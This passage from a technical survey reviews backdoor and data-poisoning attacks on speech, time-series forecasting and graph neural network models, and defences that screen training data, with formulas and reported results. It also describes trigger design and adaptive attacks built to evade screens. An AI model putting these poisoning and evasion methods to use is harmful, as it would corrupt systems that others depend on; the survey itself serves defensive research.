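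*Hidden in the Noise* (2025) tests triggers based on emotion and accent. Emotional triggers worked more than 90% of the time at a 3% poisoning rate. Accents were harder to learn. At a 5% rate, they worked 79.8% of the time on one model and about 40% on two others. As defences, the paper tries Fine-Mixing, which repairs the trained model, and a program that isolates speech from background noise. Neither screens a pool of training data, and isolating the speech cannot remove a trigger that is part of the voice.

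Transcripts are also harder to screen because they have no fixed set of classes. The DINO filter has no majority label to use, and a screen based on disturbances has to measure how much a transcript changes instead of whether a label flips. For dirty-label poison, a defender could run a trusted speech recogniser over the pool and flag recordings whose transcripts differ greatly from its output. This would easily catch the target transcript that Fortier and colleagues used, "This is a malicious sentence". A target that changes only one word would be harder to tell from an ordinary transcription error.

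Attacks on transcripts may also leave a stronger trace in the sound. Fortier and colleagues could not control a transcript with a single click, because it did not affect distant parts of the recording. They had to repeat it every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. In a ten-second recording, one click takes up about 2% of the time and the repeated clicks roughly a sixth to a fifth, so averaging over the whole recording would dilute the trigger much less.

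A downloaded audio encoder can also contain a backdoor, which developers cannot find by screening their own data. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) trained encoders to give nearly the same representation to any recording that contains a chosen sound, such as a siren, at any point.

A compromised encoder could also undermine a screen that uses it. If the same attacker added sirens to some recordings in the pool and gave them all the same false label, the encoder would put them in one cluster. A majority vote would then keep them because their labels agree, just as it kept the recordings with the loud clap. Training DINO on the pool, as Thebaud and colleagues did, avoids relying on someone else's encoder.

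## Time series

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a heart trace or the readings of a traffic sensor. A classifier gives a whole series one label, such as "normal heartbeat", while a forecaster predicts the next values from recent ones. Screens designed for labelled images need few changes to work on labelled series, because the two kinds of data are similar enough. Most of these screens fail on forecasting data, because the training examples have no labels and overlap.

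### Classifying whole series

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, tested anti-backdoor learning (ABL) and their own variant, E2ABL, on spoken Arabic digits, heartbeats and arm gestures. They poisoned 10% of each dataset with three attacks. Two of the attacks compute a trigger by optimisation, and the third uses a generative network to fit a different trigger to each series. The table gives attack success rates.

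| Collection | Average of three attacks: no defence | ABL | E2ABL | Generated triggers only: no defence | ABL | E2ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicDigits | 92.4% | 9.4% | 6.5% | 97.7% | 24.1% | 16.9% |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 91.0% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 98.7% | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| UWave (gestures) | 92.6% | 6.3% | 5.7% | 94.1% | 15.3% | 14.6% |

ABL therefore transfers well to this task, but the averages overstate how well. The two optimised attacks greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. On ArabicDigits it fell from 86% to about 70%, which an owner would probably notice. The generated triggers lowered accuracy by less than three points, and both defences performed worst against them.

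If a network learns a trigger faster than the real task, as ABL assumes, a few layers should be enough to learn it. E2ABL attaches a second, small output branch near the network's input and trains it on the whole pool for two passes. It then scores each sample by how steeply its loss has changed:

Δℓ = Σ (L_i − L_{i−1}) / (i − 1)², summed from i = 2,

where L_i is the sample's loss in pass i. The change between the first two passes has a weight of 1 and the next a weight of 1/4, so early drops count most. The 20% of samples with the steepest drops go to the small branch, which keeps learning them, while the main branch learns the other 80%. E2ABL also relabels the steepest 1% with the main branch's best guess, excluding the label it suspects the attacker chose, and returns them to the main branch. The defender discards the small branch after training.

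All this requires control of the training run. Jiang and colleagues give detection rates only for their image attacks, so a data curator cannot tell how many poisoned series they would find using the scores. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still cited E2ABL as the representative defence for time-series classification, and they note that it does not use the order of the measurements.

### Windows and channels

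A forecaster trains on overlapping windows of data from one or more channels, such as a city's traffic sensors. Each window contains L steps of history and the H steps that follow, and a new window starts at every step.

Suppose an attacker edits steps 1 to k of a channel. A window covers L + H steps in a row. The earliest window to touch the edit ends at step 1, so it starts at step 2 − L − H. The latest starts at step k. Counting every starting point between them gives

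L + H + k − 1

windows. With a 12-step history, a 12-step forecast and an 8-step edit, that is 31.

Few of those windows are complete examples of the backdoor. If the attacker's target immediately follows the trigger, only one of the 31 windows has the whole trigger in its history and the whole target in its forecast. The other 30 contain fragments or have both parts on the same side of the boundary between history and forecast.

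This makes the poisoning rate ambiguous. BackTime, a 2024 attack that most later work uses as its benchmark, fits its triggers to the surrounding readings. In the usual tests it starts an edit at 3% of the time steps, in 30% of the channels. If the edits were 8 steps long and started at random moments, 1 − 0.97³¹, or about 61%, of the windows would contain some altered data, but only 3% would contain the complete trigger and target. ASSET and Meta-Sift assume that less than half the pool is poisoned, which would be true here if only the windows with the complete trigger and target counted as poisoned, but false if every window with altered data did.

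### Measuring a defence without classes

Nguyen and colleagues tested their thirteen adapted defences on the datasets PEMS03 (358 traffic sensors), Weather (21 channels) and ETTm1 (seven channels from electricity transformers). They used the forecasting models FEDformer, TimesNet and SimpleTM. They left out activation clustering because it needs classes.

A forecaster never picks a wrong class, so they measure two errors instead. The clean error, MAE_C, is the mean absolute error on ordinary inputs. The attack error, MAE_P, is the mean absolute gap between the forecast for a triggered input and the attacker's target, so a defender wants it to be high. A defence could raise the attack error simply by ruining the forecaster. They therefore combine the two in a "forecasting defense effectiveness rating":

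FDER = [max(0, ρ_P) − max(0, ρ_C) + 1] / 2,

with ρ_P = 1 − MAE_P(undefended) / MAE_P and ρ_C = 1 − MAE_C(undefended) / MAE_C.

A defence that changes nothing has an FDER of 0.5. For FEDformer on PEMS03 under BackTime, TimeGuard raised the attack error from 10.76 to 41.23 and the clean error from 16.09 to 16.84. These errors give a ρ_P of about 0.739 and a ρ_C of about 0.044, so FDER is (0.739 − 0.044 + 1) / 2, or 0.847.

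FDER rises as forecasts move away from the attacker's target, even if those forecasts are wrong. With TimeGuard, SimpleTM's forecasts were on average 174 away from the target when the trigger was a fixed random pattern, but only 37 away under BackTime with a target of the same shape. Much of the 174 is probably due to the model reacting oddly to an unusual input rather than returning to normal forecasting, yet FDER is higher in that case.

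The table gives FDER on PEMS03, averaged over the three models.

| Defence | Random trigger | BackTime | Needs clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.502 | 0.539 | No |
| ABL | 0.493 | 0.509 | No |
| Fine-pruning | 0.633 | 0.623 | Yes |
| PDB | 0.693 | 0.639 | Yes |
| TimeGuard | 0.868 | 0.808 | No |

Fine-pruning removes parts of the trained network that clean inputs rarely activate, then trains the rest further on clean data. PDB plants a second backdoor that the defender controls and can reverse. This adaptation of PDB required the defender to know the length of the attacker's trigger, which is unrealistic.

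Spectral signatures did slightly better against BackTime only because they scored 0.663 with SimpleTM. They scored 0.509 with FEDformer and 0.444 with TimesNet. STRIP, adapted to measure how much forecasts vary when the defender blends in other windows, had an AUROC of 0.518 against the random trigger and 0.501 against BackTime, both close to guessing.

### Why the adapted screens fail

Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons, one of which is signal dilution, because the attacker alters only 30% of the channels. The best evidence comes from their own method, TimeGuard. When they made it accept or reject whole windows instead of single channels, its FDER fell from 0.868 to 0.478 against the random trigger and from 0.808 to 0.507 against BackTime.

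Their other reason concerns the loss, since ABL relies on it falling faster on poisoned samples. With FEDformer on the Weather data, the loss on poisoned windows instead converged to the clean level within the first few passes, so it barely distinguished the two. A classifier can label a poisoned sample by recognising the trigger, but a forecaster must still predict a series of exact numbers. Many windows also contain only fragments of an edit, and these blur the difference further because they are hard to predict but don't carry the whole backdoor. This would explain why ABL does well on labelled series and fails on forecasts, although no experiment here separates the effect of continuous output from that of overlapping windows.

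### TimeGuard: building a trusted pool for each channel

TimeGuard screens each channel in each window separately. It starts with a small pool of trusted channel-window pairs and adds more during training. The forecaster learns only from its errors on pairs in the pool.

TimeGuard uses two tests to select the first members. In one, it trains a second network for ten passes to predict the past from the future. The attacker teaches the model to predict the target from the trigger but doesn't need the reverse prediction to work, so poisoned units should often be hard to reconstruct backwards. TimeGuard keeps the 20% of each channel's units with the lowest backward error.

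The other test screens for units that are suspiciously alike. It computes the correlation r between two units, giving the most weight to steps near the boundary between history and forecast, where the trigger meets the target. A step four places from the boundary gets about 14% of the full weight. The distance between two units is 1 − r, and each unit's score is its average distance to its 20 or 32 nearest neighbours. TimeGuard keeps the 20% with the highest scores. A unit must pass both tests, so if the tests were independent, the first pool would hold only 4% of the data.

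The argument for the second test is a bound on how far a triggered forecast can be from the attacker's target:

error ≤ N_b M ε / (N_p exp(−γσ²)) + L_T σ.

Here N_p and N_b are the numbers of poisoned and clean training examples, σ is the typical distance from the triggered input to the poisoned examples, and ε is the largest similarity between the triggered input and any clean example. M limits how far the clean examples' outputs are from the attacker's target, γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and L_T limits how quickly the attacker's target changes with the input. The bound treats the forecaster as a weighted average of its training examples. Both of its terms shrink as σ shrinks, so a backdoor is more reliable when the poisoned examples are tightly clustered around the triggered input.

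But this is an upper bound, which shows that a tight cluster helps an attacker but not that the attacker needs one. Nguyen and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who spread the poison out and trained it to pass the backward test. Without a defence, the average attack error rose only from 14.2 to 15.3, so the backdoor still worked nearly as well. TimeGuard's FDER fell from 0.808 to 0.744, still well above the other defences' scores against the ordinary attack.

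After ten passes on the first pool, TimeGuard trains for 90 more while the pool grows from 20% to 50% of each channel's units. At each update, it shortlists the units that least resemble their neighbours and adds those with the lowest loss to the pool. Shortlisting by distance matters more than the initial tests. Without it, when units were chosen by loss alone, FDER fell to 0.607 against the random trigger and 0.586 against BackTime. Dropping both initial tests reduced FDER only to 0.852 and 0.799.

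TimeGuard does less well on ETTm1, where it scored 0.652 against BackTime, about the same as PDB's 0.648, and clean error rose by 14%. It still helps when an attacker poisons every channel, with an FDER of 0.748 on PEMS03 compared with 0.690 for PDB. Training takes about 1.6 times as long as normal on PEMS03 and 3.5 times as long on a dataset with 2,352 channels. The pool changes as the model learns, so a curator cannot run TimeGuard once and hand over a cleaned dataset.

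### What a forecasting backdoor must leave in the data

*The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeTime, a method that screens the series before training. It is based on the fact that an attacker can disguise the trigger but must still include the values the model should learn to predict after it.

Let X be a history, and let T be 1 if that history ends with a trigger and 0 if it does not. Y₀ is the future that would naturally follow, and Δ is the attacker's change to it. The model trains on

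Y = Y₀ + TΔ.

Proposition 1 states that any forecaster f that minimises the expected squared error satisfies

f(X, 1) − E[Y₀ | X, T = 1] = E[Δ | X, T = 1],

where E[· | X, T = 1] is the average over all cases with that triggered history. In words, the trigger shifts the forecast by exactly the attacker's average change.

The forecaster can respond to the trigger because it is part of the history. The average of the possible targets minimises expected squared error, so f(X, 1) = E[Y | X, T = 1]. After a trigger, Y = Y₀ + Δ, so the forecast is the average of Y₀ plus the average of Δ. If the average of Δ is zero, the forecast is the natural one and there is no backdoor.

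If a road would naturally carry 200 cars after a certain history, and the attacker's edits add 60, 80 or 100 equally often, the forecaster learns to predict 280. If the edits instead add or subtract 80 at random, it learns 200 and the attack fails. The attacker can vary individual edits but has to keep a common part, here an average of 80 extra cars, and each new edit makes that part easier to estimate. If the variations are independent, the error of the estimate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of edits, for both the defender and the model.

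The proposition describes an ideal forecaster with unlimited data and squared error. Obioma and colleagues mostly trained with Smooth L1, a loss that gives large errors less weight, but SafeTime worked about as well against BackTime when they retrained FEDformer with squared error and with absolute error. A larger gap is that the proposition requires an average change for each triggered history, but the shape of that change can differ between histories. For example, an attacker could push traffic up after some histories and down after others. SafeTime looks for a repeated shape, so the evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

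### Comparing with the same time of day

Ordinary time series also contain repeated shapes, so a screen that flagged every repeat would flag normal patterns such as the morning rush hour. In the traffic data, a stretch of one sensor's readings has a typical correlation of about 0.2 with the same stretch the next day. In a dataset of electricity use, the typical correlation exceeds 0.9 for some selections of time points.

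SafeTime tests whether a shape repeats more than the time of day explains:

1. Find bursts, which are moments when a channel, or a group of channels together, changes unusually sharply for that time of day.
2. Cut out the 24 steps around each burst, leaving out the burst itself, and rescale them so that only the shape matters.
3. Average the shapes across the group's bursts to make a template. When testing a member of the group, build the template from the other members, so that a channel cannot supply the evidence against itself.
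4. Measure how well the channel matches the template at the bursts, on average.
5. Move each burst by a random whole number of days and measure the match again. Do this 200 times.
6. Subtract the average of the 200 results from the original match and divide by their standard deviation.

Rush hour still lines up after a shift of whole days, so it adds about as much to the shifted matches as to the original one. A planted shape that appears at 8:05 on scattered days mostly stops lining up, so it adds little to the shifted matches. If the original match is 0.9 and the shifted ones average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the channel scores (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.05 = 12.

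SafeTime then compares each score with those of other channels and sets a threshold that rises with the number of tests, to about 5.3 for 358 channels and 20 candidate groups. A separate test compares a channel's bursts with one another, in case the attacker altered only that channel. Finally, SafeTime predicts each suspect channel from the non-suspect channels and checks whether the repeated shape remains in the prediction errors. Without this last stage, false flags on five unpoisoned datasets rose from 16 to 47.

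### Relabelling from the other channels

A flagged channel contains poison at moments the defender may not have located. SafeTime therefore replaces all of that channel's training targets, using a linear regression on the unflagged channels at the same moment:

x̂_{c,t} = β_{c,0} + Σ β_{c,j} x_{j,t}, summed over the unflagged channels j.

Here x̂_{c,t} is the new value for channel c at time t. The defender fits the regression outside the suspicious stretches and drops time steps that fit badly. The histories are unchanged, but an estimate of normal traffic now follows any trigger that remains in them, so the model learns to ignore it. The defender doesn't need to find the trigger, and anyone can train any forecaster on the result.

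Obioma and colleagues tested this on five datasets, six forecasting models and four published attacks. They count an attack as successful when a triggered forecast is closer to the attacker's target than to the true future values. Forecasts can meet this criterion by chance, so they subtract each model's success rate without the trigger from its rate with the trigger and call the difference the implanted effect.

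SafeTime identified 99.8% of the channels attacked by BackTime and by TDBA, which can delay its target. It cut BackTime's mean implanted effect from 0.644 to 0.013. On the same data, TimeGuard with its published settings left an effect of 0.181. SafeTime also reduced average clean error by 8%, because the poison had made the undefended models worse at ordinary forecasting.

Triggers also disturb forecasters trained only on clean data. BackTime's triggers produced an effect of 0.115 in such models, so the effect that remains with TimeGuard is only about 0.07 above the clean-model level. TDBA's triggers had an effect of 0.207 on clean models and 0.185 on undefended poisoned ones. The attack therefore seems to have implanted little beyond the ordinary response to its trigger, and SafeTime's reduction of the effect to 0.030 is better evidence that it makes forecasters robust than that it removes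 a backdoor.

The two defences differ more clearly on the Weather data, where BackTime's success rate was 69% with TimeGuard and 11% with SafeTime. Nguyen and colleagues had reported an FDER of 0.874 for TimeGuard on Weather, with a partly different set of models. Many forecasts may still follow the attacker even when FDER is high.

### An attacker who can run SafeTime

In the adaptive test, the attacker knows SafeTime's settings, has the exact series and can run the screen on each candidate poison. The attacker varies the planted targets and redraws the channels SafeTime flags, for up to six rounds. Across the five datasets, SafeTime still caught 351 of the 352 attacked channels. Attacks that kept all their channels had effects of 0.61 to 0.95 before the defence. When the attacker kept either the published target or its average rise, the remaining effect was at most 0.015.

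In the electricity data, the attacker kept a backdoor in the missed channel by restoring the other 95 channels to their clean values. The backdoor's effect was 0.542 in one version and 0.565 in another, and SafeTime reduced these only to 0.495 and 0.559. This may be enough for an attacker who needs only one channel and does not care which.

Obioma and colleagues also tested targets that pushed each channel in the direction it was already moving, a case the averaging argument does not cover. SafeTime flagged all 107 attacked channels on PEMS03 and 95 of 96 in the electricity data. The triggers probably contributed to this result as well as the targets. When the team kept the triggers on PEMS03 but removed the malicious targets, SafeTime still flagged all 107 channels, because the triggers appeared in all of them at the same moments. It also flagged all 107 when they removed the triggers and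 kept the targets. Either kind of synchronised edit can therefore expose an attack, which helps detection but means that SafeTime is less purely a test of targets than Proposition 1 suggests.

Spreading the edits over different moments in different channels made them harder to find. For one such poison, SafeTime flagged 88 of the 107 channels. That poison's implanted effect was only 0.048 before any defence, so the attacker lost most of the backdoor's effect in making the edits harder to find.

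### When SafeTime does not apply

The attacked channels must be a minority, because the others supply the new targets. When BackTime attacked half the channels, SafeTime still found at least 98.8% of them in all but one test. In that test, which used a poison built for the PatchTST model in the electricity data, SafeTime found only 1 of the 160 attacked channels and left an effect of 0.949.

Each channel must also be predictable from the others. On the traffic and electricity datasets, the other channels explain a median of 93% to 98% of a channel's variance. On Weather, they explain less than half for 4 of the 21 channels. SafeTime also flagged eight Weather channels in unpoisoned data, and relabelling them raised clean error by 4.4% on average and by 37% for one model. Under another attack on Weather, SafeTime found all six poisoned channels but also flagged nine clean ones, and FEDformer's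 clean error tripled. A defender can test predictability before relabelling by holding out some clean-looking days and predicting each channel on those days from the other channels.

SafeTime works only if the malicious target recurs in a form its tests can detect. It needs at least three bursts to test a channel or group. On PEMS03, it missed a poison with few edits and a small trigger in a single channel, though the poison's effect was only 0.135.

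The comparison also relies on a daily cycle. Vibration readings from a machine may not have one, so a defender would have to shift the bursts by whole turns of the shaft or find some other natural period. If the data has only one channel, the defender has no other channel to relabel from. TimeGuard's distance test is probably the better starting point in that case, because it compares a channel's windows only with one another, but the defender must also control the training.

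## Graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, and each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. A molecule is a small graph of atoms, while a payment system is one very large graph of accounts. A model for molecules labels whole graphs and a model for payments labels single nodes, so the two need different screens for poisoned data.

### Whole graphs and single nodes

In graph classification, the pool contains many separate graphs, each with one label. The network computes a representation for every node and combines them, often by averaging, into one representation of the graph. Defences screen whole graphs, so most image screens work with few changes, although averaging can dilute a small trigger's effect on the graph's representation.

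Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe the first such attack in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*. They picked random nodes in some training graphs, replaced the links among them with a chosen pattern (the trigger), and changed the graphs' labels. In one test, each graph showed a Twitter account with its followers and the accounts it followed, and the model had to spot fake accounts. With 5% of the training graphs poisoned, 82% of fake accounts with the trigger passed as genuine, compared with 19% without the attack.

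In node classification, the pool is a single graph in which some nodes have labels, such as a citation network of papers labelled by subject. The attacker typically attaches a few new nodes (the trigger) to some labelled nodes (the victims) and gives the victims a false label. The screen now checks individual nodes and has to find both the trigger nodes and the victims. Trigger nodes usually have no label, so a loss-based screen can score only the victims.

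### How a trigger spreads

In a graph neural network, nodes combine their features with their neighbours' features in rounds, a process called message passing. Suppose each node has one feature, and in every round it replaces its value with the average of its own value and its neighbours' values. An attacker links three trigger nodes, T1, T2 and T3, to one another and links T1 to a victim, V. V has one clean neighbour, A, and A has another clean neighbour, B. The trigger nodes start at 36 and the others at 0.

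| Node | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 36 | 27 | 27.75 |
| T2 and T3 | 36 | 36 | 33 |
| V (victim) | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| A (clean) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B (clean) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first round, V becomes (36 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 12. In the second, A becomes (12 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 4, although the attacker did not alter A directly. B is three links from T1, so T1 cannot affect it in two rounds. In general, a node in a network with K rounds can influence only nodes within K links of it, as Yang, Li and Li explain in *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024).

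A screen that compares representations may therefore flag A as well as V. The example also shows why attackers use several trigger nodes. With T1 alone, V would end at 10 instead of 13, because T2 and T3 help keep T1's value high. Clean neighbours lower V's value. If V had ten instead of one, its value after the first round would be 3 instead of 12.

### Loss and homophily

In 2024, Lin and colleagues tested the isolation step of anti-backdoor learning (ABL) on four collections of molecules and proteins. They poisoned 10% of the graphs with GTA, an attack that trains a generator to fit a trigger to each graph, and isolated the 10% that looked most suspicious. The table gives the share of the isolated graphs that were poisoned, for ABL and for their own method, MADE. Because they isolated as many graphs as they poisoned, this share is also the detection rate, the share of poisoned graphs that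 were isolated.

| Collection | ABL | MADE |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 34.00% | 82.00% |
| PROTEINS | 89.97% | 94.38% |
| PROTEINS_full | 10.11% | 92.1% |
| ENZYMES | 92.92% | 93.75% |

On PROTEINS_full, ABL did no better than random selection. Lin and colleagues argue that graph networks learn clean graphs about as fast as poisoned ones, so the loss barely separates them. However, they illustrate this with training curves for PROTEINS, where ABL worked well.

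The difficulty of the real task may also matter. An undefended network classifies about 96% of clean AIDS graphs correctly, so clean graphs soon have a low loss too. On ENZYMES its accuracy is only 36%, which should leave most clean graphs with a high loss and make the poison easier to detect. PROTEINS_full does not fit this pattern, since the network is about as accurate on it as on PROTEINS.

MADE relies mainly on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to resemble each other. Its score for a graph G is the average similarity across all links:

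homo(G) = (1 / |E|) Σ cos(x_i, x_j), summed over the links (i, j),

where |E| is the number of links, x_i is the feature list of node i, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Suppose a molecule has 20 links with a similarity of 0.98 each, and an attacker adds three links between nodes with a similarity of 0. The score falls to (20 × 0.98) / 23, or about 0.85.

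That happens to match the measured gap on AIDS, where poisoned graphs averaged 0.85 (standard deviation 0.06) and clean ones averaged 0.98 (standard deviation 0.02). On the other three collections, the gap was between 0.09 and 0.18.

MADE flags graphs whose score is more than one standard deviation from the pool's average, then adds the graphs with the lowest loss until it isolates the chosen share. On AIDS, the figures above give the whole pool an average of about 0.967 and a standard deviation of 0.047, so the lower limit is about 0.92. If the scores are normally distributed within the clean and poisoned groups, this limit catches about 88% of the poison and flags roughly 0.1% of clean graphs. But in a clean pool, the standard deviation falls to 0.02, and the same rule flags about one graph in six.

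In a separate test on the AIDS dataset, isolating 10% of the graphs by loss alone caught 38% of the poisoned graphs. Isolating them by homophily alone caught 81%, and using both caught 82%, so loss added almost nothing to homophily.

### Small collections

Removing clean graphs by mistake does more harm when the dataset is small. ENZYMES has 600 graphs in six classes, or about 100 per class. If 60 are poisoned, a defence with a 5% false positive rate would remove 27 of the 540 clean graphs. Spectral signatures, set to remove 15% of every class as on CIFAR-10, would remove 90 graphs, at least 30 of them clean. SPECTRE needs thousands of samples per class for its robust estimates, so it is a poor choice here.

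ABL reduced accuracy on ENZYMES to 16.7%, the chance level for six classes. False alarms are unlikely to be the main reason, because about 93% of the graphs it isolated were poisoned. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the unlearning step, which raises the loss on whole graphs and so damages what the network learned from their clean parts. An ENZYMES graph has about 33 nodes, and a trigger usually occupies only a few of them.

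MADE is designed to remove only the trigger. It scores each node by how closely its representation, after a learned projection, matches those of its neighbours. It keeps the full weight of links between the 90% of nodes with the highest scores and weakens other links between dissimilar nodes. On ENZYMES, MADE reduced the average attack success rate across three types of network to zero, and average accuracy was 39.6%, compared with 35.6% without the defence. The model must also apply the link weights when it makes predictions, so a data curator can use only the isolation step.

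### Explaining a prediction

GNNExplainer looks for the part of a graph that a trained network relies on for a prediction. It gives nodes and links weights between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to preserve the prediction while keeping as little of the graph as possible. In a poisoned graph, one would expect the remaining part, the explanatory subgraph, to be the trigger.

Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, found this too unreliable for a screen. In one molecule, the explanation kept all six of the trigger's links. In a protein, it mixed parts of the trigger with clean parts, and in a citation graph it kept the trigger's nodes but lost most of its links. They therefore combine seven measures:

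- The network's confidence when it receives only the explanatory subgraph.
- The explainability score, which is the change in the prediction after removing the subgraph minus the change after removing everything else.
- Connectivity, or how densely the original graph links the subgraph's nodes.
- The variance in the number of links per node across the whole graph.
- The same variance within the subgraph.
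- The "elbow", the step at which the explainer's own loss falls most sharply.
- The "curvature", or how far that loss has fallen by the elbow.

Poisoned graphs should have an earlier elbow and higher values on the other six metrics. But small triggers reverse the expected directions for the last two metrics, so the method rescales these by their distance from normal clean values.

The defender needs trusted clean graphs to set the limits. Downer and colleagues use 50 in their examples, although MUTAG, one of their collections, has only 188 graphs. They set each limit so that a quarter of the trusted graphs exceed it in the suspicious direction, and recommend flagging any graph that exceeds at least two limits. If the seven measures were independent, this rule would flag more than half of all clean graphs.

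They report F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged graphs that are poisoned and equals 1 for a perfect screen. With the two-measure rule, the average F1 was between 0.71 and 0.80 for each of six attacks. These scores probably overstate the method's performance, because the tests probably contained a larger share of poisoned graphs than the stated 20%, which raises F1. For clean-label attacks, the average F1 was 0.779 and the average accuracy was 56.6%, which is impossible if only 20% of the scored graphs were poisoned.

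Downer and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that trains a generator to add links that GNNExplainer will give little weight, and repeatedly retrains a stand-in classifier on the resulting poison. With the two-measure rule, the average F1 fell only from 0.786 for random triggers to 0.723. The best result was 0.859, on MUTAG, but it required four measures, a number a defender could not have known to choose. The attack targets only the explainer's weights, so an attacker who optimised against all seven measures might evade the screen more often.

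### A guarantee for small triggers

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that a small trigger could not change a prediction. Their defence, a form of randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a graph. Each copy keeps the links among a random selection of node pairs and deletes all other links. The network classifies every copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. If the trigger is small enough, most copies contain none of it, so it cannot change the result.

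On the Twitter graphs, this method cut the attack success rate by 39 percentage points when the trigger was 20% as large as an average graph, while accuracy fell by only 2 points. With 30% triggers, it cut the attack success rate by less than one point. The proof covered neither size, because it did not extend to triggers as large as 10% of an average graph. A trigger with T nodes can alter T(T − 1)/2 node pairs, so increasing T from 6 to 13 raises the number of pairs from 15 to 78. The method also does not remove any poisoned graphs from the pool.

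### Triggers that blend in

Attackers who target single nodes have designed triggers to evade particular defences. The Prune defence cuts links between dissimilar nodes, but the UGBA attack makes trigger nodes resemble their target nodes, which largely preserves homophily. Outlier detection flags nodes unlike the rest of the graph, but the DPGBA attack trains its trigger nodes to match the graph's distribution of features.

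*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) introduces RIGBD, which looks for victim nodes instead. It repeatedly drops random links and flags nodes whose predictions vary widely, since a victim's prediction changes when it loses its link to the trigger. SPEAR avoids this test by changing a few of the victim's own features and adding no links.

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with its own, CoGBD. The table gives attack success rates on Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers.

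| Defence | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.78% | 99.63% | 96.61% | 97.27% |
| ABL | 31.37% | 55.13% | 96.90% | 97.12% |
| Prune | 20.59% | 97.34% | 20.81% | 99.56% |
| Outlier detection | 59.56% | 0.00% | 94.10% | 99.41% |
| RIGBD | 9.74% | 13.21% | 12.40% | 62.28% |
| CoGBD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Prune stopped most DPGBA attacks on Cora because a node can look normal for the whole graph but differ from its neighbours. But on Flickr, a network of photographs, DPGBA succeeded against Prune 92% of the time.

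CoGBD compares each node's features with the combined features of its neighbours. On OGB-arxiv, a network of about 169,000 papers, the average similarity was 0.83 for clean nodes, −0.10 for the GTA attack's trigger nodes and 0.09 for DPGBA's. UGBA's trigger nodes averaged 0.80, close to the clean average, but its victims averaged 0.71. SPEAR's victims averaged 0.09, compared with 0.81 for clean nodes.

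Pan, Chen and colleagues prove that any effective attack makes the average similarity lower for poisoned nodes than for clean ones. The difference may still be too small to identify individual poisoned nodes. On Flickr, SPEAR's victims averaged 0.310 and clean nodes 0.320.

CoGBD therefore uses more than this one similarity. It trains a network to reconstruct features and gives each node the error

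e = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖m − m̂‖² + β‖x − m̂‖².

Here x is the node's feature list, m is the combined feature list of its neighbours, x̂ and m̂ are their reconstructions, and α and β weight the terms. The last term compares the node with its reconstructed neighbourhood. By default, CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors.

On OGB-arxiv, this method found 86% to 100% of the victims and 69% to 100% of the trigger nodes, depending on the attack. It flagged 3% of the training graph's roughly 135,000 nodes, or about 4,100. SPEAR poisoned only 565 nodes, so at least 86% of the nodes flagged in that attack must have been clean, even though the false positive rate was below 3%.

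CoGBD allows for these mistakes by giving each node a weight based on its error during training. When Pan, Chen and colleagues removed the weights, accuracy under GTA fell from 65.1% to 60.5%.

### Influence on the neighbours

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAETORIAN, which also reconstructs features but treats a low error as suspicious. It hides a node's features and predicts them from the surrounding nodes. Trigger nodes that follow a repeated pattern are easy for the network to memorise, so their features are easy to predict. CoGBD instead treats a high error as suspicious, because it looks for nodes that don't match their surroundings. A defender who copies either method therefore also needs to copy the details of its reconstruction.

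PRAETORIAN's second score measures a node's influence. It hides the features of node i, reruns the classifier, and computes

S(i) = (1 / |N(i)|) Σ [KL(y_j, y′_j) + JS(y_j, y′_j)], summed over the neighbours j.

N(i) is the set of node i's neighbours, y_j and y′_j are the predicted probabilities for neighbour j before and after the change, and KL and JS measure the difference between them. Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker must use either a few influential nodes or many nodes that work together to change a victim's label. The first option raises the influence score, while the second should make the trigger easier to reconstruct.

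Results on OGB-arxiv support using both reconstruction and influence to find trigger nodes. Reconstruction alone found 87% of the DPGBA attack's trigger nodes but none of GTA's, while influence alone found 89% of GTA's but none of DPGBA's. The combined method found 89% of GTA's and 87% of DPGBA's.

PRAETORIAN ranks the labelled nodes by a combination of the two scores and cuts the list at the largest gap. It acts only if at least five suspicious nodes share a label, which helps prevent false alarms. On four unpoisoned graphs, it flagged at most 3.2 nodes on average. Across four attacks on each graph, it found 95% of victims and 91% of trigger nodes, and over 98% of the nodes it flagged in each group were poisoned. The tests did not include SPEAR, whose triggers have no separate nodes to find.

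### Removing the nodes may not be enough

Despite this accuracy, deleting the flagged nodes and retraining left an average attack success rate of 66%. Yang and colleagues reduced it to 0.55% by also training the model to stop predicting the attacker's label for the flagged nodes.

The trigger itself may cause some of that 66%, even without a backdoor. DPGBA's triggers imitate the surroundings of nodes in the target class, and Pan, Chen and colleagues note that a model trained on a cleaned graph can still respond to them. Zhang and colleagues had measured a similar effect when classifying Bitcoin transactions. A network trained only on clean data gave the attacker's label to 40% of the relevant test graphs without a trigger and to 51% with one. Removing poison from the training data would not eliminate such errors.

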